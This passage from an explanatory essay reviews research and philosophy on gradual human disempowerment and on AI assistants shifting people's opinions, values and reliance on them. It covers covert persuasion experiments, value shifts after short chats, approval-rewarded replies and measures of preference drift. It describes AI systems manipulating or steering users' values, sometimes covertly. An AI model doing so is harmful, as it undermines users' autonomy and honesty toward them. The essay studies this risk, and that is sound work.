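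The part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument most relevant to human goals is about culture, which they say "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". If AI systems write much of what people read, and people turn to AI companions for friendship and advice, AI will help form the preferences that companies and governments are supposed to serve. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern spreading through AI models. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody persona called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, later models learned from them, and even other companies' models could easily be prompted to act like Sydney.

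A system can also stop giving people what they want even when everyone in it does their job. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. An AI system that did exactly what the company wanted could still serve its users badly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people whose assistants carried out every request could still lose control if they could no longer choose or revise their goals.

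### Replies to the argument

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition could take power from most people, but probably not from everyone unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they did not reliably serve human interests. Even without wages, people who own capital would have income, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The few people running leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate. The essay's guess is that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

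The essay argues that even if AI produced most culture, people with money would still decide what sells. It also argues that people who chose badly would visibly suffer, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that people would lose their influence as consumers. It is a weaker reply to the claim that culture shapes what consumers want, because people whose wants have changed will spend their money differently. Copying also works only if people can still recognise flourishing, and a community that judged a good life by its members' online following would copy the wrong people.

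The essay also sets out the strongest case its author could make that everyone would lose power. The author found it more convincing than expected, but still thinks it much more plausible that some people would keep their power. In the scenario where everyone loses power, people gain an advantage by using AI systems that do not fully serve human interests, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Careful people join in to avoid falling behind, and they change their beliefs too because they want to feel that their actions are sensible. Strategic adaptation would then become internalisation, the step for which the evidence from law schools and newsrooms is weakest.

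*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that would slow it down, but people have often organised against new technologies or changed how they used them. The history of rankings only partly supports this objection. Deadspin's editorial staff resigned after new owners told them to write only about sport and fired an editor who resisted. But nearly every American law dean signed a letter against *U.S. News*, and the ranking kept its strong influence over their schools for another two decades.

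Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, so studying today's chatbot conversations can test only parts of their argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone.

### How assistants differ from ranking systems

An assistant puts less pressure on people than a ranking does in two respects. A ranking makes people compete, so even a dean who despises the list has a reason to respond to it. Someone who asks an assistant for advice is usually not competing with anyone, and can ignore the answer without losing students or advertisers. The assistant also doesn't compare them publicly with others, and Voinea thinks public comparison strengthens the effect of metrics.

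An assistant can adapt to the person in ways that a ranking cannot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares assistants with social media feeds. A feed learns from clicks and mostly chooses among existing posts. An assistant can ask people what they want and why, then write a reply that addresses their latest objection. An assistant with memory can also use what it learns about someone's marriage when advising them about their career. Li and colleagues present these differences as reasons to investigate, and stress that the comparison does not prove assistants cause harm.

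The same abilities could help people protect their goals. People can ask an assistant, unlike a league table, to take account of an unusual ambition. A student can tell it to give her hints and to refuse if she later begs for the answer. Alice's case shows the limits of such instructions, since the assistant still has to decide what to do when she changes her mind. An assistant might also help someone resist value capture by asking what they mean by a vague goal. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that, when someone asks for health advice, works out that they care about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. A less careful assistant could turn the same request into a daily step target and ask about it every morning.

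People who want to resist a ranking know what they are resisting. Deans could look up the weights in the *U.S. News* formula, and Gawker's writers could see their traffic on the wall. Google kept its formula secret, but everyone could see where a page ranked. An assistant shows its users no such score. If approval ratings have shaped its advice, users see only a helpful reply and may come to think of the resulting goal as entirely their own.

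Outsiders also have less to examine. Shen could compare newspapers' headlines before and after Facebook's announcement because the newspapers had published them. Li and colleagues note that a conversation with an assistant may be visible mainly to the user and the assistant's provider, and the user may not see the stored profile or the objective that guides the replies.

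## What have experiments and usage records found about assistants changing people?

Researchers have mostly studied assistants' effects on people through experiments with paid participants, though one team with access to a provider's records has analysed real conversations. Some experiments asked for an opinion on a single issue. Others measured how much weight people give to broad values, such as achievement or tradition, or asked whom they would turn to for comfort or advice. None of these is quite the same as a goal. For example, a voter who turns against a policy after learning what it costs may still have the same goals as before.

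### Opinions on a single issue

Assistants can change people's opinions when instructed to take a side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote about a debate with help from a model that favoured one side. The participants' own attitudes later leaned the same way. Most did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. In another study the paper describes, five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. Chats with a neutral chatbot did not change people's judgements, though people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

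These experiments guarantee a persuasive conversation, which may seldom happen in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore built their own chatbot and ran an experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three American states (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

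Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. In a calculation they had not planned in advance, Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. The covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

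The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to argue for basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page to create more openings. But rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who received the argument because they had the covert version, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to it.

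Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks, which counts against the idea that small nudges steadily add up. The influence may have worn off between mentions. The effect was larger, at about 0.10, among people who'd had a conversation suited to the subject in the day before the final survey, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

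Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterwards, so they do not know how long it lasted. In a side experiment, they had participants talk with a chatbot told to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. In all these studies, a researcher chose the direction of influence, so none tested whether an assistant would push people in some direction because training had rewarded it for approval.

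### Values after ten minutes of conversation

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an assistant could change people's priorities without being instructed to steer them. They gave each of 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online, all of which set the writer's own interests against those of other people. In one, the writer had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where a partner wanted to live. In another, an 18-year-old hoped to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third writer provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just agreed to rent a home two hours away.

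Participants read a dilemma, wrote advice and answered 19 questions from a standard values questionnaire. Each question describes a person who cares about something, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a scale from 1 to 6. Participants then did the same for two more dilemmas, with new questions each time.

Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text that set out the considerations on each side and was based on replies from the same three models. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, promote any value or settle the question.

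Rahman and colleagues measured what they call personal focus by taking the average score for values such as independence and achievement and subtracting the average for values such as tradition and concern for others. A score of zero means equal weight on both. All four groups started below zero, meaning they put more weight on the social values. After the second round, the three groups that had talked to an assistant were above zero.

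Compared with the people who had only read, the ChatGPT group had moved 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) towards personal focus, the Claude group 0.38 (0.46) and the Gemini group 0.31 (0.37). These shifts are about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came from higher scores for achievement and power, while people's ratings of their concern for others hardly changed.

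One task later, the differences between the groups had almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08 points. The groups that had used AI fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the readers rose by 0.11, which accounted for about a third of the narrowing. Every group ended somewhat above its starting point. Answering three rounds of questions about such dilemmas may itself have shifted people slightly towards personal focus.

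Psychologists distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, from the values most active during a particular decision. The quick return suggests that the conversations affected the active values. That could still matter to someone who asks an assistant about a job offer and accepts it an hour later. But Rahman and colleagues did not score what participants advised, so nobody knows whether the shift changed any decisions, even ones about strangers' lives.

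The cause is also uncertain. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain some of the effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that all three models moved people in the same direction because they share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, but they did not test this, for example by comparing models with different values. How much participants liked or trusted the assistant did not predict how far they shifted, so asking users whether an assistant seems balanced would be a poor way to detect such effects.

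### Turning to AI instead of people

Other studies have asked whether using AI changes whom people want to confide in. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them at random to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

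Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that using AI draws people towards it, but in their analysis of 944 people, most of the gap seems to have opened because those who talked to a stranger became more willing to do it again. They had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. The share of this group choosing AI fell from about 62 per cent before the chat to 45.5 per cent after it. Among those assigned to AI, about 68 per cent had already chosen it before the chat, so their preference barely rose. The questions before and after the chat differed slightly.

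A longer trial, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a person. They could choose both.

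| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in preference for a person. The groups started at different levels by chance, but these differences remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for that. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, and the non-personal group used the same chatbot for the same month, the personal conversations probably caused the change. This is the clearest case so far of an assistant changing people's preferences, and the open-ended group suggests that it can happen when people choose their own topics.

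It is less clear that anyone's goals changed. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to AI found it more emotionally supportive than they had expected. They may then turn to a chatbot for the same comfort they used to seek from a friend. Their goal would have changed if they also came to care less about having close friends. The study did not measure this, or whom people later confided in. The analysis also leaves out most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they did not complete the daily tasks or surveys, so it may overrepresent people who enjoyed talking to a chatbot.

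*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports other results from the same trial, including loneliness and time spent with other people. In the updated version, neither the assigned topic nor the use of voice instead of text had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. The month of conversations therefore changed what people said they would prefer but did not detectably change how much they socialised. The two papers describe the same 981 people, so they are not independent evidence.

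Larger trials may detect effects that this one missed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that people could enjoy talking to a chatbot and still end up lonelier. If so, chatbots may harm some people's well-being without necessarily changing what they want. Loneliness might even make someone value company more.

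### Does it matter how well the assistant knows someone?

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether an assistant that remembers its users influences them more. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot kept no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey about their personality and life.

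Personalisation made little difference to most of the results. People did not feel closer to the chatbots that knew more about them, and were no more likely to regret sharing information with them. They were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Repeated use seemed to matter more. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent. They also became more willing to say it was acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things.

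People also became less comfortable asking other people for advice if their chatbot either had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations, but not if it used their survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels more like a machine when it draws on a questionnaire and more like a friend when it recalls earlier conversations. But this would not explain why the chatbot with no personal information had the same effect as the one that remembered. The difference between the profile group and the group with no personal information was also fairly small, and was statistically reliable for advice from experts but not from friends.

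Every group used AI, so the study cannot show that AI caused the changes they shared. Five days of thinking about strained friendships and personal boundaries could make people more wary of asking a friend for advice, even without AI. A comparison group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would help separate the two explanations.

### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

In experiments, researchers usually choose the subject and pay people to talk about it, whereas usage records show what people choose to bring to an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models classified and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy.

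The study looked for three kinds of "distortion potential":

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant might give someone false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is watching them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** a user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether they are a good person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** a user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to a partner after an argument.

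Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

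Potential for harm does not always lead to harm. The study compares an assistant to a doctor, who has considerable power over a patient because the doctor controls access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands their illness. Whether that power harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. Likewise, a woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative may accept a confident answer that she would later reject, accept one that she had already reached herself, or close the window and ask her sister, and the transcript would look much the same in each case.

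To identify actual harm, the researchers looked for signs such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found realised reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and realised action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back upset. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. These people had acted against their values, but they could recognise this because they still held those values.

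The study found no cases of realised value judgement distortion, the kind closest to a change in goals, but its method was unlikely to detect any. A person who has fully adopted an assistant's moral outlook has nothing to regret, and someone who notices the change months later is unlikely to return to the same conversation to mention it. The study also analysed each conversation separately, so it could not track changes in what a person cared about over time.

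In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. One would expect this if training for approval could reward such replies, but it does not show that the replies changed anyone. Most users in the value judgement cases had asked for a verdict, and people tend to like an adviser who agrees with them.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant may have changed, or different people may have chosen to leave ratings. The classifications are also fairly rough. The AI model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation "severe" when a person would rate it "moderate".

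### Have any of the changes lasted?

Few studies have followed people long enough to find a lasting change. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, such as escaping stress or finding company, tended to report more problematic use a year later, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with the rest of their lives. Whether people used AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it.

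The study did not measure values, and problematic use is not a sign that someone has adopted new ones. A person who wishes they could stop talking to a chatbot at two in the morning still wants to sleep. Someone who had stopped minding would be harder to detect, because they might no longer describe their use as a problem.

Another study followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. According to 404 Media, the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time. Participants chose whether to use chatbots, so a divorce or a move to a new town could have increased both their loneliness and their chatbot use. As Li and colleagues point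 out, an assistant may contribute to a person's isolation, be a response to it, or both.

None of these studies shows that an assistant has lastingly changed anyone's goals. The longest-lasting effects in the experiments were on opinions and moral judgements, and came from chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. The shift in values faded within a single session. The OpenAI trial found a change in preferences after a month, but measured it as soon as the month ended. The year-long studies measured loneliness or problematic use instead of what people wanted from life.

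A short conversation may still be able to change people's values. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. An assistant that encouraged similar reflection might have a similar effect, even if no one intended it.

Frequent use could matter even if each effect is brief. Someone who consults an assistant before every important decision may make each one while the shift towards personal focus lasts. They might take a job in another city, and later a promotion that keeps them there, even if their usual priorities returned the same evening each time. This would change the direction of their life without a lasting change in their goals. No experiment has tested this, because Rahman and colleagues gave each participant only one conversation.

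## Which changes in what people want are harmful?

An assistant could lastingly change someone's goals without harming them. Teachers, friends and having a child all change what people want, and most people are glad of it afterwards. Judging whether a change is harmful requires a standard, and the main candidates lead to different conclusions.

In the first of two invented examples, a court reporter at the Courier used to care whether her stories led to anything. After five years of watching live traffic figures, she cares about traffic for its own sake and checks it on holiday. In the second, a 24-year-old music teacher talks to an AI assistant about his work most evenings for a year. Its replies focus on pay and promotion, and he comes to want a career as an actuary. In both examples, what the person wants has really changed, and would not have changed without the software.

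### Values made to fit an institution

In value capture, a simplified outside value takes over someone's reasoning. Nguyen objects to this mainly because such values fit people badly. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks people find good values by trying out a goal, noticing whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and adjusting it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder grades, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and came home rested and happy.

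Metrics are hard to adjust in this way because institutions need them to mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor land, and only local people could tell how big it was. A distant official could manage acres much more easily, although ten acres might be enough to feed a family in one place and too little in another.

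Page views, like acres, are a uniform measure that ignores differences in quality. Reading a report that led to a retrial counts the same as checking when the clocks go back, because managers and advertisers want one figure for every story. A reporter cannot change what the figure counts, so if she adopts it as her own standard, she leaves it to others to decide what good reporting is.

Nguyen thinks this problem remains even when people consent, because they can only accept or refuse the values as a whole, as with a software licence. He contrasts this with how a friend taught him to love jazz. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did.

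Nguyen accepts that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, which weakens his argument. If the reporter is absorbed in chasing traffic, the feelings that should warn her of a bad fit will instead suggest that the goal suits her. Nguyen could reply that a narrow value also narrows her attention, so she no longer notices what she is missing. But then boredom and interest are less reliable guides than his argument requires.

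The argument also applies less strongly to the music teacher, because an assistant can fit its advice to his temperament and his debts. Nguyen is undecided about whether controlling one's own values is good in itself, and his objection is to values that fit a person poorly. If actuarial work suits the teacher, that objection gives little reason to call the change harmful. It would apply more strongly if the assistant pushed all its users towards pay and promotion, whatever they were like.

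### When a crude value is worth having

Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. Cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates require millions of people to pursue the same target, and a precise target can be worth using even though it is crude. He sees much less benefit in everyone sharing a standard for music, fitness or family life. He therefore recommends "value federalism", in which people share some values with the whole world, share others with a small community, and hold some on their own.

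Even people who set their own targets lose something when they work together on a large scale. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff settled on targets of 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted more creative work from new staff, but nobody could track that over the years. The targets were reasonable for a campaign, but would be poor guides to what makes a good colleague. Similarly, the Courier's staff might need a shared traffic target to keep the paper open, but the reporter could work towards it without judging her own stories by it.

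Ridge (2021), in *The value of value capture*, objects more strongly that people sometimes need an oversimplified value to protect their long-term interests. Tampere University's *Value capture in gamification can help deal with addiction* summarises the argument with the example of alcoholism. One drink does little harm, so a person who weighs each drink separately can always justify the next. Someone who cares only about an unbroken run of sober days may do better. Nguyen allows for simple rules that people review from time to time, but an alcoholic who reviews the rule every evening may drink. The summary also notes that such absolutism is dangerous, because a person who believes that one drink ruins everything may give up after the first lapse.

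Writers disagree about whether scores and fitness trackers help people govern themselves. Nguyen cites the game designer Jane McGonigal, who argues that scores do good by making dull tasks fun. He also cites Owens and Cribb, who think fitness trackers may help people deliberate but cannot remove the social inequalities that stop them from acting on their decisions. Nguyen thinks the trackers also make people's deliberation worse.

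### Asking the person before or after

Perhaps the people concerned should judge, but their verdict would depend on when they were asked. Before the change, the reporter would have been dismayed to learn that she would one day call a court exclusive a flop, and the teacher would have laughed at the idea of becoming an actuary. They would have called both changes bad then, but they are content now and would call them fine.

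The earlier self may not know enough to judge the change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People without children cannot know what it will be like for them, and having a child will change their priorities. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The music teacher could ask himself that about a new career, but only if he realises that it could change his priorities as well as his salary.

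The later self has a different bias, because it judges the change using preferences that the change helped produce. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, and does not notice that this is the reason. Elster distinguishes this from learning, as when the fox tastes the grapes and dislikes them, and from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible.

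Elster's distinction suggests testing a changed desire by restoring the missing option and seeing whether the old desire returns. If the Courier gave the reporter back her court hours and she took them eagerly, her love of traffic was probably a way of coping with losing them. The teacher's case might also involve sour grapes. If local schools had been cutting music posts, he might have lost interest in teaching even without the assistant's influence. The test is less reliable after many years, when the reporter might refuse the court hours because she no longer trusts herself to do the job.

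Sometimes both selves have adapted to inequality. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems influence preferences, cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and whether they stand up for themselves. A woman brought up to expect little may want little at both 20 and 60, and her steady contentment would then satisfy both standards of endorsement.

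Whether people endorse a change in what they want can also depend on when they are asked. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen spent years assuming that success in philosophy meant climbing the journal rankings. He became so bored that he nearly left the profession, then went back to following his curiosity. If asked midway through those years, he might have said he endorsed the goal of climbing the rankings.

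One compromise, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew and described by Tomašev and colleagues, is to weigh together the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the teacher now rates a life of teaching at 8 out of 10 and actuarial work at 3, but will later rate teaching at 4 and actuarial work at 8. With equal weights on his present and future selves, teaching scores higher, by 6 to 5.5. If his future self gets 60 per cent of the weight, actuarial work scores higher, by 6 to 5.6. The answer depends on weights that someone has to choose, and any weight on the future self rewards the assistant for having changed him.

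### How the change came about

We can judge a change in what someone wants by whether they could see the influence, had reasons for the change, and could have refused it. Because this standard depends on how the change happened, we don't have to choose between what the person wanted before and what they want now.

The reporter's case is mixed. She could see the screen on the wall and knew who had put it there. But Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that metrics look so objective that people do not realise there was a choice to make. Perhaps nobody argued to her that a story's worth lies in how many views it gets, and she may have picked up the idea from how her colleagues talked, as Nguyen did with journal rankings. She could have refused to care about the figures, though she might have lost her job if she had refused to act on them.

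The teacher could easily refuse, and every reply included reasons. But his case fails the test of openness, because he did not know that the replies favoured pay and promotion. An assistant could disclose this bias, but people may not be able to correct for it. In the writing experiments described earlier, warnings did not reduce the influence of a model that favoured one side.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it resolves a conflict, as when someone uses respect for the other person to decide when to be honest and when to be tactful. The reporter could say that her old standard had an omission, because a story has to be read to inform anyone. That would justify caring about readers as well as results, but she has stopped caring about results. The teacher may have a better case if he had never thought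 about how he would pay for a family.

Edelman and colleagues also describe an attempt to put such judgements into practice. A language model interviewed Americans about difficult requests, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first cited a command from the Bible but, after reflection, spoke of giving her the chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation. Of the participants, 89 per cent considered the process and its result fair, but their approval does not show that the new answers were wiser. The model's questions may also have influenced the values people expressed.

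How a change came about can't be the whole standard either. Parents teach toddlers to share long before the children can assess the reasons or refuse, and few people think this wrongs them. An open and well-argued conversation can also persuade an adult to join a cruel cause.

### What the change leads to

Another approach is to judge a change by how people's lives go. The reporter may be happier than before, while people in the county know less about their courts. The teacher may earn twice as much, while his school has no one to run the choir. The reporter's new goal would seem good if we counted only its effect on the reporter, but it might seem harmful if we counted everyone affected.

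Judging outcomes also requires an idea of a good life that does not depend entirely on what the person now wants. Otherwise the reporter's rising traffic counts as success because she wants traffic. Kanwal and Tran define their target as a person's true experienced well-being, which includes satisfied preferences and objective aspects of flourishing. They accept that nobody can observe it directly. If we judged only by outcomes, we would also have to approve of an assistant that secretly steered the teacher into a job that happened to suit him, though many people would resent being steered this way if they found out.

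### What AI researchers have chosen

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, uses authenticity and accurate beliefs as its standards. People are authentic when they judge and act in line with their own values, which the paper defines as lasting principles that each person has to discover for themselves. An assistant that substitutes its own judgement for someone's may therefore disempower them, even if the intent is to help.

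The study does not treat every change or every kind of dependence as harm. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but can still live by their values. People may also defer to others by choice, as adults do in some relationships. Under this standard, the question for the teacher is whether he discovered that he cares about security or absorbed the idea from the assistant. That may have no clear answer at 24, when his values are still forming. Nguyen warns against treating value capture as a contest between a free individual and society, because people get most of their values from others.

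Kanwal and Tran combine several standards instead. They would let an AI system pursue a person's well-being only within these limits:

- **Coherence:** it should not set someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another.
- **Later endorsement:** the person should not reject the result when they look back at the end of a chosen period.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move preferences too far or too fast from a baseline.
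- **Accurate beliefs:** it should not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- **Open options:** when it is unsure what the person wants, it should preserve their ability to choose later.

These limits partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A system could pass the test of later endorsement by changing the person until they approved, but the limit on influence would make that harder. The teacher's assistant would break the rule on beliefs if it exaggerated actuaries' pay, and the rule on options if it urged him to resign before he had tried the work. If it did neither and changed him slowly, it might pass every test. Kanwal and Tran leave open how much influence is too much and what baseline to use, though they suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system.

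### The risk of freezing people's values

Protecting people's present values also protects their prejudices. Edelman and colleagues give the example of societies that once accepted slavery and came to reject it. A model that records only preferences can represent this change only as one ranking replacing another, not as progress. An assistant that preserved a slaveholder's values in 1780 would have helped him go on believing that slavery was acceptable.

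Tomašev and colleagues extend this concern to institutions. In one version of their model, social conditions would change at a steady pace if institutions didn't hold them close to what people currently value. Institutions slow this change, dividing the steady pace by 1 + (k ÷ w) × (1 + a ÷ m), where k is how strongly institutions follow people's values, w is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, a is how strongly an assistant pulls users towards its profile of them, and m is how quickly it updates that profile. If k equals w and there are no assistants, social conditions change at half the steady pace. If k equals w and a equals m, they change at a third of it.

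The model shows how assistants could slow social change, but that change need not be moral progress. An assistant that slowed change could just as well keep people from accepting a cruel practice that was becoming popular. In the model, values are better the more closely they match what current conditions reward, so an abolitionist in a prosperous slave society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claim, and accept that resisting social pressure can be morally necessary.

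Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing against a no-intervention baseline is not enough when existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Intervention may be necessary in those cases, and someone has to decide which changes are improvements. Their rule on accurate beliefs avoids part of this problem because it covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. An assistant could correct a slaveholder's false beliefs about the people he enslaved, but many slaveholders knew the facts and had no such beliefs to correct.

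If an assistant's influence were limited, friends, books and events could still change people's values. But the limit would apply equally to an assistant that talked a slaveholder out of supporting slavery and one that talked an abolitionist into supporting it. A process standard could permit both conversations if they were open and honest and each person was free to leave. Adopting this standard would mean accepting that some people would end up with worse values.

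## How could a drift in human preferences be detected?

Nobody can enforce a limit on how far an assistant may shift people's values without a way to measure the shift. The music teacher who came to want an actuary's career shows why measuring it is hard. A researcher has to infer what he wants from what he says and does. His wants would probably have changed a little over the year anyway, and nobody can observe how they would have changed without the assistant.

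Asking people about their preferences may change their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often work out their preferences when someone asks about them. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were the same. A monthly survey about pay may cause a teacher to start thinking about pay.

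### Comparing two paths

Preference drift includes every gradual change in what people want. To isolate the part that an AI system caused, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's preferences under the system with the preferences they would have had under a baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's way of behaving and π₀ for the baseline. E is the average over possible outcomes, and d is any suitable measure of distance.

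Suppose the teacher's concern for pay starts at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. At three later checks it is 5, 6 and 7, but without the assistant it would have been 4, 5 and 5. The differences are 1, 1 and 2. By the last check his concern for pay has risen by three points, and the assistant has caused two of them.

Kanwal and Tran would limit both the sum of the gaps, which is 4 here, and the gap at each check. They describe the second limit as a cap on the speed of change, but as written it caps only the size of the gap, so a sudden jump would pass if it were small enough.

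The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the system does. Suppose a pupil's interest in chemistry rises by three points with an AI tutor, but would have risen by two points with a human tutor and not at all without a tutor. The AI tutor's influence is three points compared with no tutor, but one point compared with a human tutor. For a general assistant, the baseline might be no assistant, a friend's advice or last year's version. Comparing with last year's version would show what the update changed, but would miss any influence that both versions share.

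Averages can also hide large shifts. If an assistant makes one teacher care two points more about pay and another two points less, their average stays the same. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a group that the system harmed, though badly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings.

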